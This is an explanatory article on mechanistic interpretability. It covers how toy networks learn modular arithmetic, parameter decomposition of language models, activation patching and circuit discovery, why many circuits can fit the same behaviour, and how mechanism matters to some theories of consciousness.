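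The two networks therefore differ in how strongly they favour the right answer. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the second network's scores, and the Clock formula only 75%. A researcher who examined the embeddings alone would have found circles in both networks and probably inferred that they used the same algorithm. Zhong and colleagues also found that small changes in a network's width or its use of attention could switch it from one algorithm to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of Pizza side by side, and others used neither algorithm.

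*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* later argued that these solutions are the same at a more abstract level. It noted that earlier studies also disagreed about how many frequencies the networks used. Simple networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers on the clock, while transformers used far fewer.

What researchers find also depends on how they describe the weights. In networks that had learned modular multiplication, earlier studies found that all frequencies were in use, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to listing the numbers in their usual order. On a clock with 7 hours, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3:

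| Exponent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

We can use exponents to turn multiplication into addition. To multiply 2 by 4 modulo 7, we add their exponents, 2 and 4, and look up 6 in the table. The answer is 1, which is correct because 8 is one more than 7. Once the analysis used these exponents, which mathematicians call discrete logarithms, the embedding had only a few frequencies and the neurons fell into clear groups, even though the weights were the same.

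### Why complete weights are hard to read

For modular addition, researchers knew exactly what the network was computing and could test it on every input, but neither is true of a language model. Even with a small network, knowing all the weights leaves several problems unsolved, besides the fact that units can be rescaled and reordered in ways that change the weights but not the behaviour.

One problem is that a set of weights can be split into parts in many ways. Take a layer that turns the inputs x1 and x2 into two outputs, 3x1 + x2 and x1 + 3x2. Here are two ways to split it into a pair of pieces:

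| Split | What the piece reads | Added to the first output | Added to the second output |
|---|---|---|---|
| By input | x1 | 3x1 | x1 |
| By input | x2 | x2 | 3x2 |
| By sum and difference | x1 + x2 | 2(x1 + x2) | 2(x1 + x2) |
| By sum and difference | x1 − x2 | x1 − x2 | −(x1 − x2) |

Both pairs add up to the same layer, as do infinitely many others. Which pair is more useful depends on the inputs. The split by input needs just one piece at a time if only one input is ever on at a time, while the split by sum and difference needs just one if the inputs are always equal or always opposite. But nobody can tell from the weights which inputs the network will receive. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) similarly argue in *Weights Read and Write Features* that researchers need a language model's activations to find out which parts of a weight matrix the model uses.

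Units can also take part in several computations at once. Suppose a network has to keep track of three features, A, B and C, using only two units:

| Feature that is on | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for A, a later layer can multiply the two units' values by 1 and 0, add the results and apply a ReLU. This gives 1 when only A is on. When only B or only C is on, the sum is −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0. The same method works for B and C with their own pairs of numbers. If A and B are both on, the check for each gives only 0.5, so the arrangement works best when few features are on together. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. It makes it hard to say what unit 1 does, because the unit helps to represent all three features.

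Nonlinear steps cause further trouble because they make the effect of one part depend on the others. Suppose two parts send signals p and q to a unit that outputs ReLU(p + q − 1). If both signals are 0.6, the output is 0.2, and removing either part reduces it to 0, so each part appears responsible for the whole output. If p is 2 instead, the output is 1.6, and removing the second part reduces it only to 1, even though that part's weights are the same in both cases.

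Finally, some questions about a network have a definite answer that may take far too long to compute. One is whether any combination of on and off inputs makes a network output 1. An engineer can build a network that checks a long list of conditions such as "x1 or x2 or x3". The unit ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3) outputs 1 if this condition fails and 0 otherwise, and "not x2" can be written as 1 − x2. If the network's output is ReLU(1 − the number of failed conditions), it is 1 only when every condition holds. Finding out whether the output can ever be 1 therefore means finding out whether all the conditions can hold together, which is the satisfiability problem. No known method solves every case of this problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. With 100 inputs, trying every combination would take about 10³⁰ tests.

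### Splitting the weights into simple pieces

Parameter decomposition tries to split a network's weights in a way that reflects how the network works. It writes them as a sum of simple pieces, few of which are needed for any one input. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the first version in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. Their example is a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights involved may be scattered over many layers, but the researchers expect one piece to contain them all. Removing that piece should change the output when the network uses the fact and have no effect otherwise.

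Their method trains a set of pieces, each as large as the whole network, to add up to the original weights. It also trains them so that only a few are needed for each input and each is as simple as possible. For each input, the method estimates how much every piece affects the output, using gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the weights. It then keeps only the pieces with the largest estimated effects and trains them to reproduce the network's output.

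Braun and colleagues tested this on three toy models whose mechanisms they knew. In one, a model of superposition much like the example with features A, B and C, the method found a separate piece for each feature. In another, which computed more functions than it had neurons, the method found a piece for each function. But every piece needs as much memory as the original network, and gradients give only a rough estimate of what happens when a piece is removed altogether.

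A second version, stochastic parameter decomposition, reduced the computation needed by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. A rank-one piece computes a single weighted sum of its inputs and adds a fixed multiple of that sum to each output. It can be written as uvᵀ, where v holds the weights and u holds the multiples. All four pieces in the table of splits are rank-one. The second version also removes pieces and tests the effect, instead of estimating it from gradients.

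In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted this version to transformers. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of symbols in which a special marker appeared twice, the second time at the end. The network had to repeat the symbol that had followed the first marker. This required two steps. One attention layer had to record which symbol came after a marker, and the next had to copy that symbol to the end. The decomposition matched these steps. It needed only one piece in each of five of the six weight matrices it covered, and 11 in the sixth, which has to carry the identity of any of 128 symbols.

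Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, using two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. Suppressing the pieces specific to one athlete made the model much less likely to name his sport, but hardly changed how likely it was to name the other athlete's sport.

### Random and adversarial ablation

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, went on to decompose an entire language model. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), has four requirements:

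- **The pieces add up to the original weights.** A remainder makes up any difference, and training keeps it small.
- **Few pieces are necessary for any one input.**
- **The necessary pieces are enough in any company.** They should reproduce the original output whichever other pieces are on, and however strongly.
- **Each piece is simple.** It has rank one, and training also discourages combining unrelated jobs in one piece.

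A second neural network learns to predict which pieces are necessary. For every token (a word or part of a word), it gives each piece a causal importance between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means removing all or part of the piece should make no difference to the output, and a value of 1 means the whole piece must be kept. To test these predictions, the method multiplies each piece by a number called a mask, which lies between the piece's causal importance and 1, and compares the resulting output with the original model's output.

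In the layer with outputs 3x1 + x2 and x1 + 3x2, suppose both inputs are 1, so both outputs are 4. If we split the layer by sum and difference, x1 − x2 is 0, so the difference piece has an importance of 0 and its mask can take any value. If we split by input, both pieces are necessary.

The third requirement excludes invented mechanisms. Someone could add a piece that contributes 5x1 to the first output and another that contributes −5x1. The total is still correct, and removing both pieces changes nothing. But removing only one changes the output, so under this requirement they can't both count as unnecessary. The requirement also excludes a version of Block's lookup table in which someone makes up a separate piece for each training input and calls it the only one needed for that input. Switching on some of the pieces made up for other inputs changes the output.

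Nobody can test every combination of masks, because 10,000 pieces would have about 10³⁰¹⁰ combinations even if each piece could only be on or off. The stochastic method therefore chose masks at random, but random masks can miss serious errors. Suppose 50 supposedly unnecessary pieces each add 0.1 to an output and 50 others each subtract 0.1. With random masks these contributions largely cancel, leaving an error of about 0.3, but keeping the first 50 and removing the others produces an error of 5. VPD uses random masks and also searches for harmful ones by repeatedly adjusting the masks in whichever direction makes the output worse.

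### A language model in 38,912 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and decomposed 24 of its weight matrices, which contain about 28 million parameters in total. They left out the matrices that turn tokens into activations and back. The method had 38,912 pieces available but used only about 10,000. On average, 205 of these were necessary at each token position.

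The next table shows how well the pieces predict text without the remainder. Lower loss is better. In the last column, 27% means that the pieces predict text as well as the original model did after 27% of its training.

| Pieces in use | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
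| Each piece scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The differences in loss are small in absolute terms. The original typically gives the token that actually comes next a probability of 6.7%, and this falls only to 4.9% in the last row. But language models make most of their progress early in training, so the later improvements that the pieces miss lower the loss only slightly and take a lot of compute. The 82% in the second row is weak evidence that the pieces are the real mechanisms, and the rows with ablation are a better test, because any set of pieces that nearly add up to the original weights would do well when they are all on.

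The decomposition did much worse against a strong adversary. The researchers measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones, where 0 means no change. The distance was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. The search could only weaken pieces that were supposedly not fully necessary, so some combinations of these pieces clearly do matter.

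Bushnaq and colleagues want decompositions to be more robust, but not completely robust, because an adversary may be adding up tiny contributions that never matter in practice, as in the example with 100 pieces. They suggest that a decomposition should withstand the ablations that researchers are likely to make, and admit that they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. Their standard seems reasonable for editing a model, but less reassuring for adding up explanations of single outputs into an account of the whole model, which the third requirement was supposed to make possible.

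Many pieces have roles that are easy to describe. One in the second layer is active on forms of "to be" and similar verbs, another on the word "it", and another on newlines and the ends of texts. Some computations were spread over units that researchers usually study separately. Each attention layer has six heads, which work in parallel, and one head in the second layer mostly attends to the previous token. But the two pieces behind this behaviour extend over several heads, and removing their interaction reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them.

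An explanation that uses only a few pieces can leave out a lot. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing ">" with a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues found 14 pieces that are enough for this prediction when every other piece is off. Removing two of them from the original model lowered the probability to 0.046, so these two are important. But the set of 14 failed completely once an adversary could switch other pieces on. For a similar prediction earlier in the same text, the set they found with adversarial masks had 162 pieces.

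Repeating the decomposition from a different random start mostly did not find the same pieces, as it should if there is one correct set. The researchers matched each piece with the most similar one from the second run, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.48 for what the pieces write, 0.52 for what they read and 0.28 for whole pieces. Untrained pieces scored 0.13, 0.13 and 0.01, so the agreement was well above chance but far from complete. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, the pieces are not identifiable even from the complete weights and unlimited data, and researchers should be careful about calling any one of them a mechanism of the network.

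The number of pieces the method uses seems fairly stable. It stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (under a slightly different definition of use) when the researchers made eight times as many pieces available. By contrast, transcoders, which imitate a network's layers and break their activations into features, use more features as they get larger, often by splitting one feature into several.

### Editing a piece

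Someone who understands a mechanism should be able to change it. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make their model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, so that ":" is followed by "o". Colons have many other uses, so they could not simply link ":" to "o". They found a piece that was active almost only at the start of emoticons, left what it reads unchanged, and replaced what it writes with the direction that makes the model predict "o".

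The edit worked as intended but also had some effect on other text. Bushnaq and colleagues compared it with LoRA, a standard way to train a small change to a model's weights. With 947 training examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the manual edit. With only 10, it had fewer side effects near emoticons but more elsewhere. They describe their example as cherry-picked, because they chose a task for which the model had a few dedicated pieces. The example shows that at least one piece does roughly what its label suggests, but not that most of the other 10,000 do.

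### Narrower targets and larger models

Decomposing only part of a model's behaviour takes much less compute. One way to do this is to use only the inputs of interest, as Christensen and Smith did with their two sentences, but Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* that this leaves too much undetermined. For example, if the layer from the table of splits receives only inputs where x1 and x2 are equal, a piece that reads 2x1 can't be told apart from one that reads x1 + x2, even though they behave differently when x1 and x2 differ.

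Vigouroux and Sharkey's method therefore also uses ordinary text. A catch-all component contains the weights that the pieces don't cover. This component stays on for ordinary text, so the pieces don't have to account for everything the model does. On the target inputs, an adversary can weaken or remove it, so the pieces have to reproduce the output without it.

They used this to extract the parts of the four-layer model that process CSS, the language that sets how web pages look. The extraction took about 7% of the computation needed for the full decomposition and produced 1,638 pieces. A model made of only these pieces behaved much like the original on CSS, with a distance of about 0.6 between their predictions. On every other language they tried, including English, the distance was at least 2.

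They also edited a transformer with 12 layers and 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. The model had memorised two lines that often open Python programs, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". The researchers picked two pairs of pieces that seemed specific to these lines and swapped their outputs. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its predictions barely changed on most other text. This is better evidence than an ablation, because removing a piece can break a behaviour for many reasons, whereas this swap had to produce a particular new behaviour. But Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that short memorised phrases are an easy case.

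Cao and colleagues worked with much larger models, up to Qwen-3-8B (about 8 billion parameters), by decomposing one weight matrix at a time. Their method ties each piece of the matrix to a feature of the activations, and the piece is active only when that feature is. They train the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output, so the method doesn't have to trace every effect through the rest of the model.

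To test whether the pieces had a clear meaning, Cao and colleagues showed a language model four texts in which a piece was active and one in which a different piece was, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. For a matrix from Google's Gemma-2-2B, the language model was right 62% of the time with their pieces and 20% with those from VPD. However, they dropped VPD's requirements that the pieces add up to the original weights and survive ablation, because including them had mixed or negative effects. Their pieces are therefore easier to label, but they don't have to pass the tests that exclude lookup tables and other invented mechanisms.

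According to Vigouroux and Sharkey, the four-layer model with 67 million parameters is still the largest anyone has fully decomposed. They estimate that decomposing the leading language models would require scaling up by several orders of magnitude. Engineers would also lack the ground truth they had for checking their results on toy models.

### Networks trained to be readable

Another option is to train a network whose weights are easier to read. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained weight-sparse transformers, in which training forces most weights to be exactly zero. If only five of a unit's 1,000 incoming weights are nonzero, a person can list everything that affects it directly. For simple tasks, the researchers could remove most of the remaining network and study the few connections that still produced the behaviour.

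Making the weights sparser made models easier to read, but it also made models of the same size less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights was still difficult. Reading a sparse model also doesn't necessarily explain an ordinary one, because two models that give the same answers may work as differently as networks A and B, or as the Clock and Pizza algorithms.

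## Finding circuits by intervention, and why several can fit

Researchers can explain a single behaviour without decomposing a network's weights. They change activations inside the network, observe the effect on the output, and infer a circuit from the results. Neuroscientists use the same logic when they silence part of a brain, but a network researcher can set any unit to any value and repeat the experiment exactly. Even with this much control, quite different circuits often pass the same tests.

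### Removing a unit

In an ablation, a researcher runs the network on an input, runs it again with one unit's value replaced, and compares the outputs. The simplest replacement is 0. This table shows what happens when we set the second hidden unit, h2, to 0 in networks A and B:

| Input (x1, x2) | A: normal output | A: without h2 | B: normal output | B: without h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
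| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At (1, 0), h2 is already 0 in both networks, so removing it changes nothing. Someone who tested only that input would wrongly conclude that h2 does nothing in either network. Removing h2 changes only A's output at (1, 1) and only B's at (0, 1).

The replacement value also matters. In A, h2 is 1 for one of the four possible inputs and 0 for the other three, so its average is 0.25. Replacing h2 with this average at (1, 0) lowers the output from 1 to 0.5, while replacing it with its value from (1, 1) lowers the output to −1. The same unit can therefore look irrelevant or very important for the same input, depending on the replacement.

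In a small single-author preprint, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found an example of this in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The model chose between two answers to questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to 0 cut the correct answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions barely changed the lead, because these neurons have nearly the same values whatever the question is. The model needs them to be on, but they don't seem to carry information about any particular city.

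### Activation patching

Activation patching takes the replacement value from a second input, chosen to lack the information of interest. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe three runs:

1. In the clean run, the network processes the original input, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupt run, it processes the altered input.
3. In the patched run, it repeats one of these runs with an activation copied from the other.

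Noising a part means copying its corrupt value into the clean run, which tests whether the part is necessary. Denoising copies the clean value into the corrupt run to test whether the part is sufficient. If A's clean input is (1, 1) and its corrupt input is (1, 0), the normal outputs are 0 and 1. Noising h1 changes the clean output from 0 to −1, and noising h2 changes it to 2, so both units are necessary. Denoising h1 gives 2 and denoising h2 gives −1. Neither restores the clean output of 0, so neither unit is sufficient alone.

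If a network had two units that could each do the whole job, the results would be reversed. Noising either one would change nothing, and denoising either one would restore the output. Something like this happens in GPT-2 small during indirect object identification, the task of continuing a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". Wang and colleagues traced a circuit for this task in 2022 and found backup attention heads that stay largely inactive until someone removes the main ones, as Chen, Jin and colleagues recount in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026).

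Testing every part by hand is slow, so researchers have automated the search. They treat a transformer as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks (the layers that process each position in the text separately). An edge connects two nodes if the output of one feeds into the other, which gives roughly 32,500 edges in GPT-2 small. A program called ACDC works backwards from the output and deletes each edge that can be patched with little effect. Faster methods use gradients to estimate the importance of all edges at once.

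The researchers then check whether the remaining circuit still does the task with everything else ablated. Many studies inadvertently weaken this check by keeping all the outgoing connections of every selected part, instead of only the selected connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Testing a proposed algorithm

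A circuit shows where a computation happens but not what it is. Causal abstraction tests a proposed algorithm by swapping values inside the network and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

Suppose we think that A computes "at least one, and not both". We guess that h1 represents "at least one input is on" and h2 represents "both inputs are on". The test works like this:

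1. Choose a base input, such as (1, 1), and a source input, such as (1, 0).
2. In the algorithm, keep "at least one" from the base, which is true, and take "both" from the source, which is false. The predicted output is on.
3. In the network, keep h1 = 2 from the base and take h2 = 0 from the source. The output is 2.
4. Compare the two. If we count anything above 0.5 as on, they match.

With four possible inputs, there are 16 pairs of base and source. All 16 match, so the interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that the algorithm predicts correctly, is 100%. But if we require an output of exactly 0 or 1, only 10 match, because h1 can be 0, 1 or 2, while "at least one" can only be true or false. An algorithm that counts the active inputs and then subtracts would match all 16 under either standard.

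The test can also reject an algorithm. B computes which input is on without the other. In A, each hidden unit has the same value for (1, 0) as for (0, 1), so the hidden layer does not distinguish these inputs, and no swap there could have the effects that B's algorithm predicts.

In a larger network, a variable may be spread over many units, so researchers train an alignment map, which re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates and convert the result back into activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) notes that most studies allow only linear maps, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

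### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues checked whether such tests leave only one explanation by training networks small enough for them to list the candidates. Their main example computes exclusive or (XOR) with two hidden layers of three units each.

They first tested every possible circuit in the network by removing everything else, and found 85 that still gave the right answers. For each of these, they then listed every way to read its units as logic gates, such as "and" and "or", that fitted the activations. This gave 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of 536 per circuit.

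We can use Network A to show how one unit can have several readings. Its hidden unit h1 can be 0, 1 or 2. If we draw the line between 0 and 1, h1 means "at least one input is active", and if we draw it between 1 and 2, h1 means "both inputs are active". Only the first reading works in A, because under the second, nothing in the hidden layer would distinguish one active input from none. If we added a copy of h1, the copy could make that distinction, so we could read the original either way.

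Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and using interchange interventions to look for it in the network. They tested only two algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to groups of units with perfect accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

When the hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

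These counts probably overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations, but if a network contains two copies of a unit, calling either location wrong seems too strict. They also tested each circuit only with the rest of the network removed, so some of the 85 may be circuits that can produce the right answers but that the full network doesn't rely on. The perfect matches for two different algorithms are still a real conflict. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't resolve it either, because selecting for sparsity left more than one candidate.

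### The same circuit for unrelated tasks

Studies in 2026 found related problems in language models, so the concern extends beyond toy networks. We would expect a model's circuit for addition to differ from its circuit for picking the right name. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) checked this for six tasks in five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each example of a task, they estimated which 10% of the model's parts mattered most. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of the examples.

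When the parts were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the circuits were consistent. Typically 89% of the parts that mattered for one example belonged to the task's circuit. The standard check is to compare removing the circuit with removing a random set of the same size, and removing the circuit usually did more damage. But removing a different task's circuit did nearly as much damage. On average, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, or 5.4 points more when importance was estimated differently. Many of the shared parts were MLP blocks, which may do general work that most tasks need.

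The pattern was reversed when the parts were single neurons. Removing a task's own circuit harmed the task far more than removing another task's circuit, but only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for a typical example belonged to the task's circuit. Whole components are therefore too coarse to isolate a task, and the neurons that matter vary too much between examples for one circuit to describe it.

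The circuit found also depended heavily on the method. The two ways of estimating importance produced component circuits for the same task that overlapped by only 23%, whereas one of these methods produced circuits for two different tasks that overlapped by 56%.

### Different circuits for one task

Chen and colleagues found one circuit for the name task in GPT-2, then searched for a different one by penalizing reuse of the first circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, with only 96 in common. Each chose the right name 100% of the time with all other edges set to zero. A set of 20 such circuits had an average accuracy of 99.6%. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one of these circuits, only 11 appeared in all 20.

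Chen and colleagues conclude that the task has no single mechanism and that many alternatives are active in the model at the same time. The first conclusion has good support if "mechanism" means a set of edges that is enough to perform the task. The second is less certain, because each circuit passed its test with the rest of the model switched off. Removing the first circuit from the full model also leaves 93% of the second circuit's edges in place, yet accuracy drops to 46%, which is about chance. The second circuit therefore does not take over when the first is removed, either because the 96 shared edges are crucial or because the other remaining edges interfere.

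There is some evidence that a few shared edges matter a lot. Three edges that recur across the circuits are enough for 86.7% accuracy alone, and Chen and colleagues' search could not find an accurate circuit for the whole task without them. The search did find one without them when the researchers split the task by word order, but that makes the task much easier. Within each part, the answer is always the first name mentioned or always the second, so a circuit doesn't need to detect which name is repeated.

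Some of the variety also arises because choosing between two names is a lenient test. When another search method selected circuits only for choosing the right name, two circuits could overlap by as little as 6%. When it selected them for matching all of the model's predictions, the lowest overlap was 34%.

Yavuz found alternatives within much smaller groups of neurons. In one example, a model answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Copying the values of 12 neurons from a simpler question, about the film's main character, changes the answer to "Simba". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for questions of this kind in three models. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too.

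### One mechanism or several?

Circuits with different edges may still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D and later has to continue A B C with D. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and from a mixture of them. They ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions in each of five models, which gave 75 circuits.

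The circuits for rare words looked different from those for common words and were larger. But edges that ACDC found for only one frequency band also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also swap internal activations between rare and common words without disrupting the computation. They conclude that the circuits are different samples of one mechanism.

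Networks A and B can replace each other in a larger machine, but we couldn't expect B to work if we copied h2 into it from A. Success on the same inputs therefore doesn't prove that two mechanisms are the same.

The tests could also detect a real difference. The researchers trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Ablations had already confirmed that six of these transformers used different parts for the two rules, and the circuit search found the difference in all six. But the search would have missed differences within a single head or block, so rare and common words may still be processed differently at a finer scale.

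The opposite mistake is also possible, since one circuit can contain two mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored each circuit so that 1 means it does as well as the full model and 0 means it does no better than having no circuit:

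| Circuit found from | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, mixed equally | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does well on both tasks, but most of its edges come from the two separate circuits. A researcher who saw only its scores could easily have concluded that it was a single mechanism.

Rai and colleagues then compared variants of the same task, such as sentences with two people and sentences with three. In 43 of 136 pairs, the circuit for each variant also worked on the other. In 86, it worked in only one direction, which could mean that one mechanism includes the other. In the remaining 7, neither circuit worked on the other variant, which is the best evidence for separate mechanisms.

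This doesn't contradict the copying study, which changed only how common the words were. Rai and colleagues changed the structure of the problem, and a model could plausibly handle the first and eighth boxes in a list differently.

### When almost any algorithm fits

Causal abstraction has a further problem if the alignment map can be arbitrarily complex. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, any network can then be mapped to any algorithm for the task it performs. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that each layer's activations can be set to produce any possible output.

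A flexible enough map can identify each input from its activations and assign it the values the algorithm would have. After a swap, it can set the activations so that the rest of the network gives the same output as the algorithm. This only requires the network to have distinct activations for each input and some activations that produce each output. The theorem doesn't apply to network A because (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the same activations.

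Maps like this can also be found in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested a simple algorithm for the name task on Pythia language models of several sizes. With nonlinear maps, accuracy reached 100% in models that had random weights and could not do the task. Linear maps came close to 100% only once the model had learned the task. In another experiment with a small network, however, accuracy for one algorithm stayed at about 50% even with a nonlinear map, probably because the map was not powerful enough.

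One possible fix is to allow only linear maps, but these would miss information that some networks seem to store in nonlinear ways. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear results for the name task but admit they can't formally justify this.

### Random weights, known programs and unseen interventions

One safeguard is to run the same analysis on a network that can't contain the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for chance. The paper similarly reports that even when BERT, an older language model, had entirely random weights, a probe could use its activations to predict to some extent whether a film review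 was positive.

A researcher can turn this into a statistical test by repeating the analysis on 20 copies of the network with random weights. If the trained network scores higher than all 20, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The nonlinear maps for the name task would fail this test, since networks with random weights also score 100%.

Other null models test different things. Randomising a single layer shows whether the result depends on what that layer learned. Yavuz's neurons for capital cities outperformed random neurons but failed when their values came from other questions. Li and Subramani's component circuits usually outperformed random sets of parts but barely outperformed circuits for other tasks. Comparison with random parts is therefore a rather weak test.

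Researchers can also test a method on networks whose mechanism they know. Tracr, released by Lindner and colleagues in 2023, compiles a short human-written program into the weights of a transformer. Compiled weights look quite unlike trained ones, so for InterpBench, Gupta and colleagues (2024) trained networks while forcing them to use a chosen circuit. A method that can't find the known circuit in such a network is hard to trust elsewhere. Chen and colleagues object that these benchmarks assume there is only one correct circuit. Their objection is fair for ordinary models but weaker for a network built so that parts outside the circuit don't affect the output.

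A third check is to hold back some interventions while searching for the circuit, and then predict their results. For example, removing any one of Chen and colleagues' three edges from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%. Someone who had tested only single edges would probably have predicted that removing two would also be harmless. Adversarial ablation of weight pieces exposes the same kind of error.

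The held-back cases have to differ enough from those used in the search. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps worked on new sentences that reused the same names, but their accuracy was low when the names were also new.

### Useful without being unique

A pragmatist doesn't need an explanation to be unique. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues describe a similar disagreement about neural networks. Makelov and colleagues warned that swapping activations can switch on a normally dormant pathway, so that the resulting explanation misrepresents the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied that such an explanation still lets people predict and control the network's output.

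This reply works only if researchers say what their explanation is for. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks them to state which behaviour and inputs they are explaining, which interventions the explanation should predict, what kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measured error. They should also report how much error remains, how uncertain the result is, and which null models the explanation beat. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report the whole set instead of picking one.

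One of Chen and colleagues' circuits reproduces GPT-2's choice between two names, in sentences of a few fixed forms, when every other edge is set to zero. At least 19 other circuits do about as well. These results support the claim that the circuit's edges are enough for the task, but not that they are the ones GPT-2 normally uses.

How useful a circuit is also depends on what someone wants to do with it. Someone who wants to disable one ability in a model may not care whether the circuit is unique, as long as removing it leaves other abilities intact. Most of Li and Subramani's component circuits could not be removed without damaging other abilities.

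## When a claim about consciousness depends on the mechanism

You can often predict or control a system without knowing which of several explanations of how it works is correct. You may need to know this to determine whether the system is conscious, because according to some theories of consciousness, two systems can behave identically even though only one of them is conscious.

A system is conscious, in the sense that matters most here, if it has subjective experiences, such as seeing red or feeling pain. *The unfolding argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) sorts theories of consciousness into two kinds. Functional theories explain consciousness by what a brain does with information. According to global workspace theory, for example, we are conscious of whatever the brain makes available to many of its parts at once, and brains with different wiring could do that. Causal structure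 theories explain consciousness by how the parts of a system act on each other. Integrated information theory (IIT) measures this with a number, Φ, which is above zero only if dividing the system into parts would lose some of the causes and effects inside it. According to recurrent processing theory, consciousness requires feedback, meaning signals that return to neurons earlier in the chain. Both theories imply that a feedforward system, in which signals only move forwards, is never conscious.

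### Unfolding a network

A feedforward network can copy a recurrent one, which has feedback, for any fixed number of steps. To see how, we can give network B from the first section a memory by feeding its output s back in as one of its inputs:

h1 = ReLU(s − x), h2 = ReLU(x − s), new s = h1 + h2

The memory s starts at 0, and a new input x arrives at each step. The memory flips if x is 1 and stays the same if x is 0, so s is 1 whenever the number of 1s so far is odd. For the inputs 1, 1, 1, s goes to 1, then 0, then 1. The network uses the same three units (h1, h2 and s) at every step.

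To unfold the network, an engineer builds a separate set of three units for each step. The first set receives the first input and passes its s to the second set, which also receives the second input, and so on. Three inputs therefore require nine units. The unfolded network has no loops, but it gives the same final output as the original for every possible sequence of three inputs.

| Number of inputs | Units in the recurrent network | Units in the feedforward copy |
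|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 10 | 3 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 |

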